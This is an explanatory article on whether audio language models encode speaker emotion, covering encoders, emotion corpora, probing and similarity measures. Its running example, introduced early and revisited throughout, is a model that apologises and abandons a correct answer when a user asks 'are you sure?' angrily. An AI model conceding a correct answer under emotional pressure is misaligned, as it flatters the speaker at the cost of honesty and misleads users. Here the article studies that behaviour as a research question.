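# Speaker Emotion Inside Audio Language Models and Its Effect on Their Answers

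## How a voice reaches an audio language model's answer

An audio language model is a language model that takes in speech as sound and answers in text or speech. Ordinary language models work on written text, so earlier voice assistants first had to transcribe the user's speech. An audio language model receives the recording itself, which includes the speaker's prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that figure includes people who only dictate. Researchers have begun to ask whether audio language models internally represent speaker emotion (the emotion a voice expresses, as listeners would judge it) and whether that representation affects their answers.

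In an invented example, a user asks aloud for the capital of Australia and the model correctly answers Canberra. If the user then asks "are you sure?" calmly, the model repeats its answer. If the user asks it angrily, with everything else the same, the model apologises and says Sydney. The words and the facts are the same in both cases, so what inside the model could make the answers differ?

Several things could make an audio language model give way when a speaker shouts. One is chance. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how a model of this kind draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so even the same recording can produce two different replies. The shouted words may also have been garbled, or the loudness may have disrupted the model's processing regardless of the emotion. A more interesting possibility is that the model's internal state represents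 the speaker's anger, and that this makes the model more likely to give way. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the model turns sound into an answer.

### Cascades and direct audio input

The older design is a cascade of separate models. OpenAI describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second, a language model, wrote a reply to the transcript, and the third read the reply aloud. Information could be lost between models. In the Canberra case, both recordings become the same three words, so the language model receives identical input and must give each possible reply the same probability in both runs. The anger could affect the reply only by changing the transcript, for example through a wrongly transcribed word or an added exclamation mark.

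Later systems process sound directly. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode processed and generated audio within a single model, and GPT‑Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, processes incoming sound continuously while it speaks. GPT‑Live also passes harder questions to a separate model (GPT‑5.5 at launch). A system that processes sound directly can therefore still resemble a cascade, since the user's tone reaches the second model only if the handover includes it.

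Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the contrast a precise form. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surplus is close to zero, the transcript already holds nearly everything relevant, and Billa calls the task text-sufficient. Factual questions are of this kind. Recognising emotion or sarcasm is text-insufficient, because the answer depends on prosody that a transcript leaves out. The hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks a model with direct audio input should behave just like a cascade built on the same language model, down to making the same mistakes. The "same language model" condition is there for a reason: without it, a difference between the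 two systems might only show that one of them reasons better.

Asking for the capital of Australia is a clear example of a text-sufficient question. The speaker's anger is negligible evidence of an error about a fact this settled, even though people sometimes get angry because they know better. The task therefore gives a model no reason to abandon the answer "Canberra" only when the voice is angry, and a cascade could hardly do so.

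A model with direct access to the sound may not use it. It might reconstruct the transcript internally and answer from that, which would make it effectively a cascade with a more complicated front end. Whether it does is an empirical question about the model's internal processing.

### From sound to vectors

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a good worked example because its parts are simple and researchers have studied it a lot. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model made of an audio encoder and a language model, with 8.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) in total.

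If the angry "are you sure?" lasts one second, the system first converts it to 16,000 measurements of the sound wave. From these it computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column covers a window of 25 milliseconds, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second gives about 100 columns. The grid shows loudness and timing directly and pitch indirectly, through the pattern of bands, so it still contains the cues to the speaker's anger.

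The audio encoder is a network that then turns the grid into vectors (lists of numbers). Qwen2-Audio's encoder started out as the encoder of Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), that encoder has 32 layers and represents each moment of sound with 1,280 numbers. A layer is one round of computation that revises the vectors from the layer before. The encoder also shortens the sequence, so each output vector covers roughly 40 milliseconds and the second of speech becomes 25 vectors. These vectors don't line up with words, and "sure" alone may span ten of them.

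The language model works with longer vectors than the encoder produces, so an adapter called the projector converts them. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the projector in Qwen2-Audio as a single linear map, z = Wx + b, which takes 1,280 numbers to 4,096. It has about five million parameters, a tiny share of the model's total, and everything the language model receives about the voice passes through it. Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model with a very similar encoder, uses a small multi-layer network instead.

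Other developers build the pipeline similarly. *Voxtral* (2025), the report on a model from the French company Mistral, describes an encoder, an adapter and a language decoder, with one vector for about every 80 milliseconds of audio. The newer Qwen3.5-Omni uses an encoder that the Qwen Team trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio. It compresses speech further, to one vector per 160 milliseconds according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), so "are you sure?" would become about six vectors. The Qwen Team offers the model through an online interface, which is enough for testing its answers. Reading or altering internal vectors requires a model that researchers can run themselves, which is one reason much of the research uses older open models.

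### From vectors to an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 150,000 entries in Qwen2.5-Omni). Each token has its own vector. For audio, the prompt contains a placeholder, which the projected vectors replace. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the placeholder for Qwen2-Audio sits between markers for the start and end of the audio. The language model then processes a single sequence in which some positions came from text and others from sound. In the Canberra conversation, the sequence contains the sound of the first question, the model's reply in text tokens, the 25 vectors of "are you sure?", and finally a marker that opens the model's next turn.

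This sequence then goes through the language model's layers, of which Qwen2.5-Omni has 28. The vector at one position after one layer is the hidden state for that token at that layer. Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions. For a given position i, the layer computes a weight for every position j up to and including i, based on how well their hidden states match by a measure learned in training. It then adds a weighted average of what those positions contain:

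hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V hⱼ, for j ≤ i,

where the αᵢⱼ are the weights and V is a learned matrix that selects what to pass along. (Real models run many such operations side by side in each layer.) The second step transforms each position separately. Since it never mixes positions, attention is the only way for the voice to get from the audio vectors to the end of the sequence.

The audio encoder also uses attention, but each moment of audio can draw on later moments as well as earlier ones. Qwen2.5-Omni restricts this attention to two-second blocks so that the encoder can process speech as it arrives. This hardly matters for a short "are you sure?", but if a speaker's tone sharpens over a half-minute complaint, the language model would have to combine information across blocks to track the change.

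The last token before the model begins its answer is the answer position. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, explain why this place gets special attention from researchers: the model computes the probabilities for its answer directly from the hidden state there. Each vocabulary token v has a learned vector uᵥ, and its score is the product uᵥ · h, where h is the final hidden state at the answer position (after a rescaling step). A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To compare two candidate tokens a and b, researchers usually take the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because it has a very simple form:

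ln(pₐ / p_b) = (uₐ − u_b) · h.

Suppose "Yes" and "Sorry" are the only likely first tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the voice is calm. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Yes" are then about −1.4. If the angry voice raises them by 1, the probability of "Sorry" doubles to about 0.4, but "Yes" is still more likely. A researcher who looked only at the most likely answer would see no effect, so log-odds are useful for detecting effects too small to change that answer.

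The hidden state at the answer position determines the probabilities of the first token only. Each token the model produces joins the sequence and becomes the new last position, where attention can draw on the audio again. After beginning a reply with "Let me double-check that", the model can still either keep or change its answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a component called the Thinker writes the text, so it determines whether the model abandons Canberra. A second component, the Talker, turns the text into speech with the help of the Thinker's hidden states.

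What the model learns to do with a voice along this route depends on its training. Chu and colleagues give the objective as maximising

P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, Encoder(a)),

the probability of the next text token xₜ given the text before it and the encoded audio a. Emotion appears nowhere in the formula. Tone can still enter the computation wherever it helped to predict text in the training data, and nothing in the objective confines it to the cases where it ought to count.

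### The argument in five premises

The suspicion about the angry run can now take a more exact form. It consists of five claims.

1. The model's hidden states encode the emotion in the speaker's voice.
2. That encoding can influence the model's output.
3. An emotional voice makes the model concede more often, where conceding means giving up a correct answer under pressure that contains no new evidence.
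4. The extra concessions come about through the encoding, which makes the encoding a mediator: an internal state through which the voice produces its effect on the answer.
5. It is possible to edit the encoding so that the effect goes away while the model's comprehension of speech stays intact.

Premise 4 depends on the first three, but they don't imply it. It is easy to mistake evidence for one premise for evidence of the next.

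Even premise 1 needs testing. The recording contains the anger, but speech recognition doesn't require it. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, and about 90 per cent of the training data for the encoder of Qwen3-Omni, another Qwen model, was also for speech recognition, according to *Whisper-AuT*. A network trained this way might well discard whatever doesn't help to identify the words. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden states.

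Even a successful probe would leave premise 2 open, as the log-odds formula shows. Suppose the final hidden states of the calm and angry runs differ by a vector d. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Yes" then change by (uₐ − u_b) · d. If d is perpendicular to uₐ − u_b, this change is zero, however large d is and however easily a probe can tell the two states apart. Peng and Nuchged (2026) build *Represented but Ignored* around this distinction between representing a cue and using it. When a model gets a question about tone wrong, the audio path may have lost the cue, the language model may have represented the wrong category, or it may have represented the right one but made too little use of it. All three failures can produce the same wrong answer. To find out whether a hidden state affects the output, a researcher has to change the state and observe the result, for instance by activation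 patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another.

But such an intervention shows what the model would output if the state were different, and a researcher can push the state much further than any real speaker would. The push may also change how the model names the speaker's emotion without affecting whether it answers Canberra or Sydney. It is unclear how anger should affect the answer, because a model could just as well have learned to answer an angry user more carefully and stand by what it said. So premise 3 needs its own evidence, from actual challenges that use the same words in different voices.

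Premise 4 is that the model's encoding of anger causes its extra concessions to angry voices. This could be false even if the first three premises hold. An angry recording is typically louder than a calm one, often faster, and sometimes distorted. Any of these differences could lead the model to concede more without involving the encoding, even if the encoding is able to sway answers. Testing Premise 4 means blocking the encoding while leaving the rest of the recording's influence intact, and checking whether the extra concessions disappear.

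Finally, even a state that does cause the concessions can be hard to remove without damaging other abilities. Pitch helps convey anger, but it also distinguishes the question "you're sure?" from the statement "you're sure". If the model stores anger and this distinction in overlapping directions, weakening one will damage the other. Most people would also want the model to keep some uses of emotion, such as noticing that a caller is in distress. An edit that kept the model answering "Canberra" by blurring the difference between questions and statements would fail premise 5, even if it eliminated the concessions.

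## What "speaker emotion" means in a recording

"Speaker emotion" can mean what the speaker feels, what the voice expresses, what listeners perceive or the label in the dataset, and these can differ. If a call-centre worker is furious with a customer but keeps a pleasant tone, a close colleague might still hear the anger, but a stranger probably wouldn't. Anyone adding the recording to a dataset would have to pick a label. Researchers testing whether a model's hidden states encode a speaker's anger need angry recordings, but it isn't obvious which of the four meanings should make a recording count as angry, and a claim that a model "detects anger" could be about any of them.

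### From a feeling to a label

Feeling is the hardest of these to determine, since a recording contains only sound. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, tried harder than most to record real feeling. They hired 24 professional actors, told them to be "physically and mentally experiencing the intended emotion", and gave them as long as they needed to reach that state. Listeners later rated how genuine the recordings were. But those ratings reflect how the actors came across, so they can't establish that an actor really was angry.

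The emotion an actor intends is also often different from the one listeners perceive. For the CREMA-D corpus, 91 actors spoke 12 neutral sentences in six emotions, and 2,443 people judged the clips. *CREMA-D* (Cao et al., 2014) reports that listeners picked the intended emotion 40.9 per cent of the time from the audio alone and 63.6 per cent when they could also see the actor, where guessing would give about 17 per cent. If a researcher labels clips by the actors' intentions, a clip labelled "sad" probably sounded like something else to any given listener.

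MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, takes its labels from listeners instead. Nobody asked the podcasters what they felt or meant to express. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least five people rated each clip, and the emotion with the most votes became its label. Such a label summarises what listeners perceived, which suits the study of audio language models fairly well because a model also has only the recording to go on. This is why the definition of speaker emotion refers to listeners' judgement (in practice, often a corpus label) and not to feeling, so a model could represent speaker emotion perfectly and still be wrong about what the call-centre worker felt.

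### Categories and dimensions

Some labels are categories, such as anger, sadness or fear. Others are positions on scales, which researchers call dimensions, usually arousal (from calm to active), valence (from negative to positive) and dominance (from weak to strong). The MSP-Podcast corpus has both kinds. Its raters choose one of eight categories and score each dimension from 1 to 7, and the corpus includes the average score. An angry "are you sure?" might get 2 for valence, 6 for arousal and 6 for dominance.

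Categories are easier to work with than scales but leave out a lot of detail. Busso and colleagues point out that clips in the same category can lie far apart on the scales, as cold anger and hot anger do. This matters for concessions because an icy "are you sure?" and a shouted one might affect a model quite differently.

Arousal (how worked up a speaker is) is easier to recover from sound than valence (how pleased they are), because anger and happiness change a voice in similar ways. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* (Major and Chatterjee, 2026) summarises earlier work finding that both emotions raise a speaker's average pitch, make it more variable, and make speech louder and faster. High pitch and loudness are therefore good evidence of arousal but poor evidence of valence. In the paper's own measurements of the RAVDESS recordings, average pitch at normal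 intensity didn't reliably separate happy from angry speech for either male or female actors.

Researchers measure how well a system predicts a dimension with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

where x is the prediction, y is the listeners' average rating, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if the predictions are systematically too high or too low. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) compares systems on the same Finnish recordings. Audio alone gave 0.689 for arousal but only 0.270 for valence. Adding features of the text raised valence to 0.428 and left arousal at 0.688.

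This gap has almost closed on MSP-Podcast, where a system built on WavLM, a large speech encoder, scores 0.724 for arousal and 0.722 for valence on the main test set. That system receives only audio, but a large encoder can pick up words as well as prosody from the sound, and the words probably account for much of the improvement. Human raters hear the words too, which may be why they don't always find arousal easier to judge. MSP-Podcast raters agreed with each other more about valence than about arousal, while the Finnish listeners in *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025) agreed more about arousal.

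### How machines recognise emotion in speech

Speech emotion recognition is the task of predicting these labels from a recording. In the older approach, engineers chose acoustic features such as pitch and energy, summarised each over the clip (its mean and range, for example), and trained a classifier on the resulting numbers. *Feel my Speech* (2024) describes how the field later moved through several kinds of neural network to self-supervised encoders, which are now standard.

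A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled speech, typically by predicting parts of the signal hidden during training. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are general encoders of this type, and emotion2vec applies the idea specifically to emotion. Researchers then adapt the encoder with a much smaller set of labelled clips. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes a recogniser by Wagner and colleagues that extends wav2vec 2.0 with a step that averages the vectors over the clip, a hidden layer, and an output layer with one number each for arousal, dominance and valence. Training adjusts all but the layers nearest the waveform.

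Such an encoder can learn from prosody alone. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fill in hidden stretches of prosody. The model's representations were more useful than the raw pitch, energy and voice-activity measurements, and the benefit was greatest for properties that unfold over longer stretches of speech, such as emotion.

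How well this works depends heavily on whether the speech is acted. Peng and Nuchged trained linear probes on the vectors that three audio language models pass from the projector to the language model. Tested on new speakers, the probes chose among four emotions with 79 to 92 per cent accuracy on CREMA-D and ESD, which are both acted corpora, and 69 to 72 per cent on a third, VESUS. These scores aren't directly comparable to the 40.9 per cent from human listeners on CREMA-D, because the listeners had six options and hadn't been trained on thousands of labelled clips. A probe can learn how actors tend to perform "sad" even where ordinary listeners don't hear sadness.

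Emotion is much harder to classify in natural speech. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the category task in a 2025 recognition challenge on MSP-Podcast. It combines 14 models, most of which use an automatic transcript as well as the sound. It classified 43.2 per cent of clips correctly on a test set with equal numbers of eight emotions, where chance is 12.5 per cent. The single WavLM system from Busso and colleagues gets 37.3 per cent on a similarly balanced set, and 28.0 per cent on podcasts that they annotated without first searching for emotional clips. About 58 per cent of the clips with a usable label in that last set are neutral, so a program that labelled every clip neutral would have scored about twice as high.

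Part of the difficulty is that listeners disagree. The standard measure of agreement is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on half the clips and chance would give 15 per cent, κ is 0.41. This is also the figure for MSP-Podcast as a whole, and it falls to 0.29 on the podcasts that nobody searched for emotional clips. Acted speech can do far better. In *EmoTale* (2025), a Danish corpus, two annotators reached 0.71 with each other, and 0.75 and 0.85 with the emotion the speaker had meant to act.

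In MSP-Podcast, the votes tied for 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, about 18 per cent, leaving them with no single label. The challenge left such clips out of its test set (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025), so the reported accuracies are for the clearer cases. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues kept the ambiguous clips in training and used the split votes as targets. Replacing those votes with a single label per clip lowered their models' scores by about 8 per cent on average, so the disagreement contains information.

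### What each corpus can show

Corpora differ mainly in whether the same words are spoken in every emotion, so a corpus that suits one premise of the argument may be nearly useless for another.

| Corpus | Speech | Same words in each emotion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors, 2 sentences | Yes |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors, 12 sentences | Yes |
| VESUS | 10 actors, more than 250 phrases | Yes |
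| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, scripted and improvised dialogue | No |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,641 identified speakers, podcasts | No |

RAVDESS actors speak the same two sentences ("Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door") in every emotion, so if a model's hidden states differ between angry and calm clips, the words can't be the reason. With only two sentences, though, the result might not hold for other wording. VESUS is much better for testing that, since each actor reads every phrase in every emotion, while CREMA-D is better for showing that a finding holds across speakers. None of these corpora can show that a model handles emotion outside a studio.

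MSP-Podcast has natural speech, but people who are angry on a podcast usually say angry things, so a model may succeed there by relying on the words. IEMOCAP has the same problem, and its speech is less natural. It also has few annotators. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts six in total, and *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) gives an average of about two per clip, too few to settle a disagreement. In Expresso, a studio corpus from Meta, voice actors perform speaking styles that include whispering and laughing as well as sounding happy or sad, so telling two styles apart need not involve emotion.

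"Anger" may not mean the same thing in every corpus. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) used IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and a corpus of television dialogue to find neurons that respond to particular emotions. The neurons they found with one corpus carried over only partly to the others.

### Matched content and what it leaves uncontrolled

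A matched-content pair is two recordings with the same words, and ideally the same speaker, that differ in vocal emotion. Suppose m is any measurement of the model, such as the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Yes". The effect of an angry voice over n pairs is then

D = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(angryᵢ) − m(calmᵢ)].

The words and the speaker's usual voice are the same on both sides of each subtraction, so their effects cancel if they simply add to the emotion's effect. Everything that changes with the emotion remains in D.

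Loudness is the most obvious example. Peng and Nuchged identified internal features that push two of their models towards naming one emotion or another. On CREMA-D, the strongest features had correlations of 0.51 to 0.73 with the energy of the sound. Such a feature might represent anger, or it might mostly track volume. To find out, one can turn up the calm recording until it is as loud as the angry one, and turn the angry one down. If the louder calm recording affects the model's answer just as much as the angry one did, loudness is enough to explain the effect. Changing the volume doesn't alter the pattern of stresses or the roughness of the voice, so an angry recording that still has its effect when quiet is better evidence for emotion.

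Speaking rate and clip length need similar treatment. In RAVDESS, actors took longer over a sentence when they performed an emotion strongly. Qwen2-Audio's encoder produces vectors at a fixed rate, so a sentence that takes 20 per cent longer gives the language model 20 per cent more vectors, whatever the emotion. Researchers can stretch or compress a recording to match its partner, but this makes it sound slightly unnatural.

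This matching should not go too far, because people express anger through loudness, speed and pitch. Two recordings that match in all three might no longer differ in emotion, and a result of zero would then show very little. A sensible precaution is to have listeners judge the altered recordings and keep only the pairs in which they still hear the intended emotion.

Synthetic voices avoid some of these difficulties because a speech synthesiser can produce any sentence in one voice and several emotions, including the exact challenge an experiment needs. But the instruction "sound angry", like an actor's script, only records what the researcher asked for, and the synthesiser may produce more glitches in some emotions than in others. Synthetic recordings therefore also need a listening test, like the one for VoxAffect, a set of recordings for testing whether emotional voices change answers.

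The last problem is overlap between training and test data. Two of the models in Peng and Nuchged's study, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, had trained on widely used emotion corpora. DeSTA2.5-Audio's training data included CREMA-D, so a good result on that corpus might reflect familiarity with its actors and sentences. Peng and Nuchged did not test DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D and relied on VESUS, which was new to all four of their models.

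### Some hard cases

A single recording may not be enough to distinguish emotion from a speaker's usual voice. Major and Chatterjee measured every clip relative to the same actor's neutral speech, which a model can't do with a speaker it hasn't heard before. Even after this adjustment, the actors differed a good deal. At normal intensity, emotion and the other factors in the analysis explained 51 per cent of the variation in average loudness, and including differences between individual actors raised this to 85 per cent. So a model could mistake a loud person's ordinary voice for anger, or miss the anger of someone who barely gets louder. Testing for the first error requires neutral recordings of loud speakers, which angry-calm pairs don't supply.

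Mild irritation is probably more common than rage in conversations with an assistant, yet the labels capture it poorly. In MSP-Podcast, "annoyance" and "frustration" are available only as secondary labels, which raters add after choosing a main emotion. If two raters call an irritated clip angry, two call it neutral and one hears contempt, the clip gets no main label and drops out of the test set, though all five may have heard much the same thing. The dimensions describe irritation better, as slightly negative valence and middling arousal. The spoken challenge "are you sure?", at three words and one second, would be too short to include at all. Busso and colleagues excluded clips shorter than 2.75 seconds or with fewer than five words, partly because raters need some context to judge an emotion reliably.

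The scales also fail to capture sarcasm. If someone says "oh, wonderful" in a flat voice, a rater who goes by the words might give it 6 for valence, and one who goes by the tone might give it 2. The average is 4, the same as for neutral speech. Sarcasm isn't itself an emotion, and the speaker might be amused, contemptuous or just tired. The mismatch between words and voice marks the speech as sarcastic, and the LISTEN benchmark uses this mismatch to test which of the two a model follows.

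When someone says "I'm fine" in tears, the words are reassuring, but most listeners would hear distress. By the definition above, the speaker emotion is sadness, even though the speaker is trying to hide it. The tears don't prove what the person feels, since people also cry from relief or laughter. Recognition systems may have been trained on few such cases. The transcribers of MSP-Podcast marked laughter in 78 places, and the published list of non-verbal sounds has no entry for crying.

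## Whether the model's layers contain the speaker's emotion

An angry "are you sure?" reaches Qwen2-Audio's language model as about 25 vectors. Premise 1 is that the speaker's anger is still present in these vectors, or in the hidden states that later layers compute from them. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe.

### What a linear probe can show

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs many labelled recordings through a model, saves the hidden state h from one layer for each, and trains a classifier on the saved vectors. The classifier has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for every emotion k, and gives that emotion the probability

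P(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

Training changes the probe's weights but leaves the audio language model unchanged. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on recordings outside its training set, and repeat the procedure at every layer to see how accuracy changes between the audio input and the answer. Since one clip produces many vectors, most studies average them before applying the probe, which discards the order of events in the clip.

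Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could learn to extract the emotion from almost any faithful copy of the sound, so its success would reveal little about the layer. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the layer's values. If it succeeds, the emotion can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the model uses the emotion, because the probe is trained on the researcher's labels and plays no part in the model's answer. A failed probe doesn't show that the emotion is absent, since the layer may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

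Accuracy treats a hesitant correct guess and a confident one alike. Peng and Nuchged therefore also measure V-information,

I_V(h → Y) = H(Y) − min_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f(Y | h)],

where Y is the emotion label, H(Y) is the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks at h, and V is the set of permitted probes (linear ones, in their case). The second term is the uncertainty that remains with the best of those probes. With four equally common emotions, H(Y) is 2 bits. A probe that always gave the right emotion a probability of 0.8 would leave 0.32 bits, so the V-information would be 1.68.

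V-information can grow as a network processes a recording, because a layer may rearrange its input into a form that a linear probe can use, whereas ordinary mutual information can only stay the same or shrink. Gemma-4 12B, a Google model with no audio encoder, shows this growth. It passes 40-millisecond pieces of the raw waveform through a single linear map and straight into the language model. Although the waveform contains the speaker's pitch, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe could not recover it at all from the resulting vectors. Four layers later, a linear probe explained 93 per cent of the variation in pitch.

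### How probes can mislead

Rahul and colleagues could also identify the speakers in their corpus with 99.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6. An emotion probe could therefore learn how each actor performs anger and do badly with anyone else. Testing it on speakers not in its training data removes this possibility.

Another check goes back to Hewitt and Liang in 2019. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) applies it to parts of speech by giving every word an arbitrary label, retraining the probe, and subtracting its accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference will be small if the probe is flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels. Rahul and colleagues instead shuffle the labels at every layer, which leaves nothing to learn. If a probe still beats chance on new clips after such a shuffle, the experiment has a flaw, such as near-duplicate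 recordings in the training and test sets. Peng and Nuchged got about 0 bits with shuffled labels, as expected.

Scoring above chance is weak evidence that a layer contains the speaker's emotion, though. Peng and Nuchged ran the same probes on audio encoders with random weights and got 38 to 60 per cent on four emotions, where guessing gives 25. Even an untrained network passes on crude properties of the sound, such as loudness, and these are enough to separate some acted emotions. A stricter test compares the probe with a classifier that receives only pitch, loudness and similar measurements. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the layer may contain nothing more than those measurements.

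Clip length is an easy cue to overlook. In the VoxAffect recordings, described by Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, the frustrated reading is shorter than the neutral one for 234 of 353 items. A probe that always called the shorter clip frustrated would be right 66 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues correct for this with a balanced accuracy,

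A = ½ (A_shorter + A_longer),

which averages the accuracy on items where the frustrated clip is shorter and the accuracy on items where it is longer. A probe that reads only length gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50 per cent.

### Speaking style in four models

Koduru and colleagues give the most detailed account of how speaking style passes through these models. They studied Whisper-large-v2, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B, which can reply in a cloned voice. Their recordings came from Expresso, where the same sentences occur in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. They trained each probe on three of the four speakers and tested it on the fourth, rotating the speaker left out. Guessing among the seven styles would give an accuracy of 14.3 per cent.

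Whisper retains information about speaking style, although it was trained only to transcribe speech. A probe's accuracy at identifying the style rises from 50 per cent at the first layer to 83 per cent at layer 24 of 32. The other three models have similar encoders and show a similar rise, but differ in what happens afterwards.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
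| Best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Projector | 78.5 | 81.3 | none |
| Language layers, start | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Language layers, middle | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Language layers, end | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |

(Chroma's last three rows refer to the modules that generate its speech.) Style stays about equally decodable throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, fades gradually in Qwen2.5-Omni, and drops sharply, recovers and drops again in Chroma. Koduru and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network at 19 points along these paths. It never beat the linear probe by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the drops probably don't come from style moving into a form that a linear probe would miss but the nonlinear network would detect.

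They then asked the models to describe the speaker's tone in a few words and sorted the replies by keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni was right for 53.7 per cent of clips, Chroma for 22.6 and Qwen2-Audio for 19.7. The models differed most on whispered speech, which Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94 per cent of the time and Qwen2-Audio 1 per cent.

The gap between the probe's 80 per cent and the descriptions' 20 per cent somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the probe trained on thousands of clips with these seven labels, while the models answered in their own words, guided only by a list of example tones in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Omni was marked wrong for calling some sad speech "sleepy", a fair description of slow, quiet talking. Still, Qwen2-Audio was barely better than guessing on a distinction that remained decodable through its last layer. Koduru and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled labels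 or untrained encoders, so crude acoustic features could account for much of the probe's 50 per cent at the first layer.

### Similarity between styles

Koduru and colleagues also compared the layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states are arranged. Put the states for n sentences in one style into the rows of a matrix X, put the states for the same sentences in another style into Y, and subtract from each matrix its average row. Then

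CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the sentences have the same arrangement relative to one another in both styles, apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale.

In Whisper, the CKA between styles never falls below 0.92, although the probes separate the styles easily. Both are possible because CKA subtracts the average row from each matrix before comparing them. Suppose whispering adds the same vector d to the hidden state of every sentence. The subtraction removes d, so X and Y become identical and CKA is exactly 1. A linear probe uses the states with d still in them, so it can separate the styles as long as d is large compared with the differences between sentences.

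Qwen2-Audio's projector shows the opposite mismatch, with CKA dropping from about 0.95 to 0.60 while probe accuracy stays close to the encoder's. The projector is a linear map, so if it sends different inputs to different outputs, any weighted sum of its input can also be computed as a weighted sum of its output. But it can stretch some directions much more than others, which is enough to lower CKA.

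A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that a style has disappeared. Koduru and colleagues make this point about Whisper, but then infer from a CKA of 0.98 to 1.00 that style has collapsed in Chroma's 36-layer reasoning module, which they did not probe. Style could well be decodable there.

### Words or voice

To find out what the models' tone descriptions depend on, Koduru and colleagues define a leakage ratio. If t is the tone a model names, x the sentence and e the speaking style, the ratio is

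NMI(t, x) / (NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)),

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A ratio near 1 means that the description follows the words. Qwen2-Audio scores 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or 97.7 per cent, Chroma 84.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni 27.2 per cent. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma described all seven recordings as angry, including the one with laughter.

These percentages are too high because there are many more sentences than styles, which gives the tone more chances to match a sentence by accident. When Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups by their wording and repeated the calculation, the ratios fell to 78.7 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, 31.8 for Chroma and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These figures are probably too low, because grouping also removes some real dependence on the words. The order is unchanged, but Chroma goes from mostly following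 the words to mostly following the voice, so its classification as "content-driven" depends on the version of the ratio.

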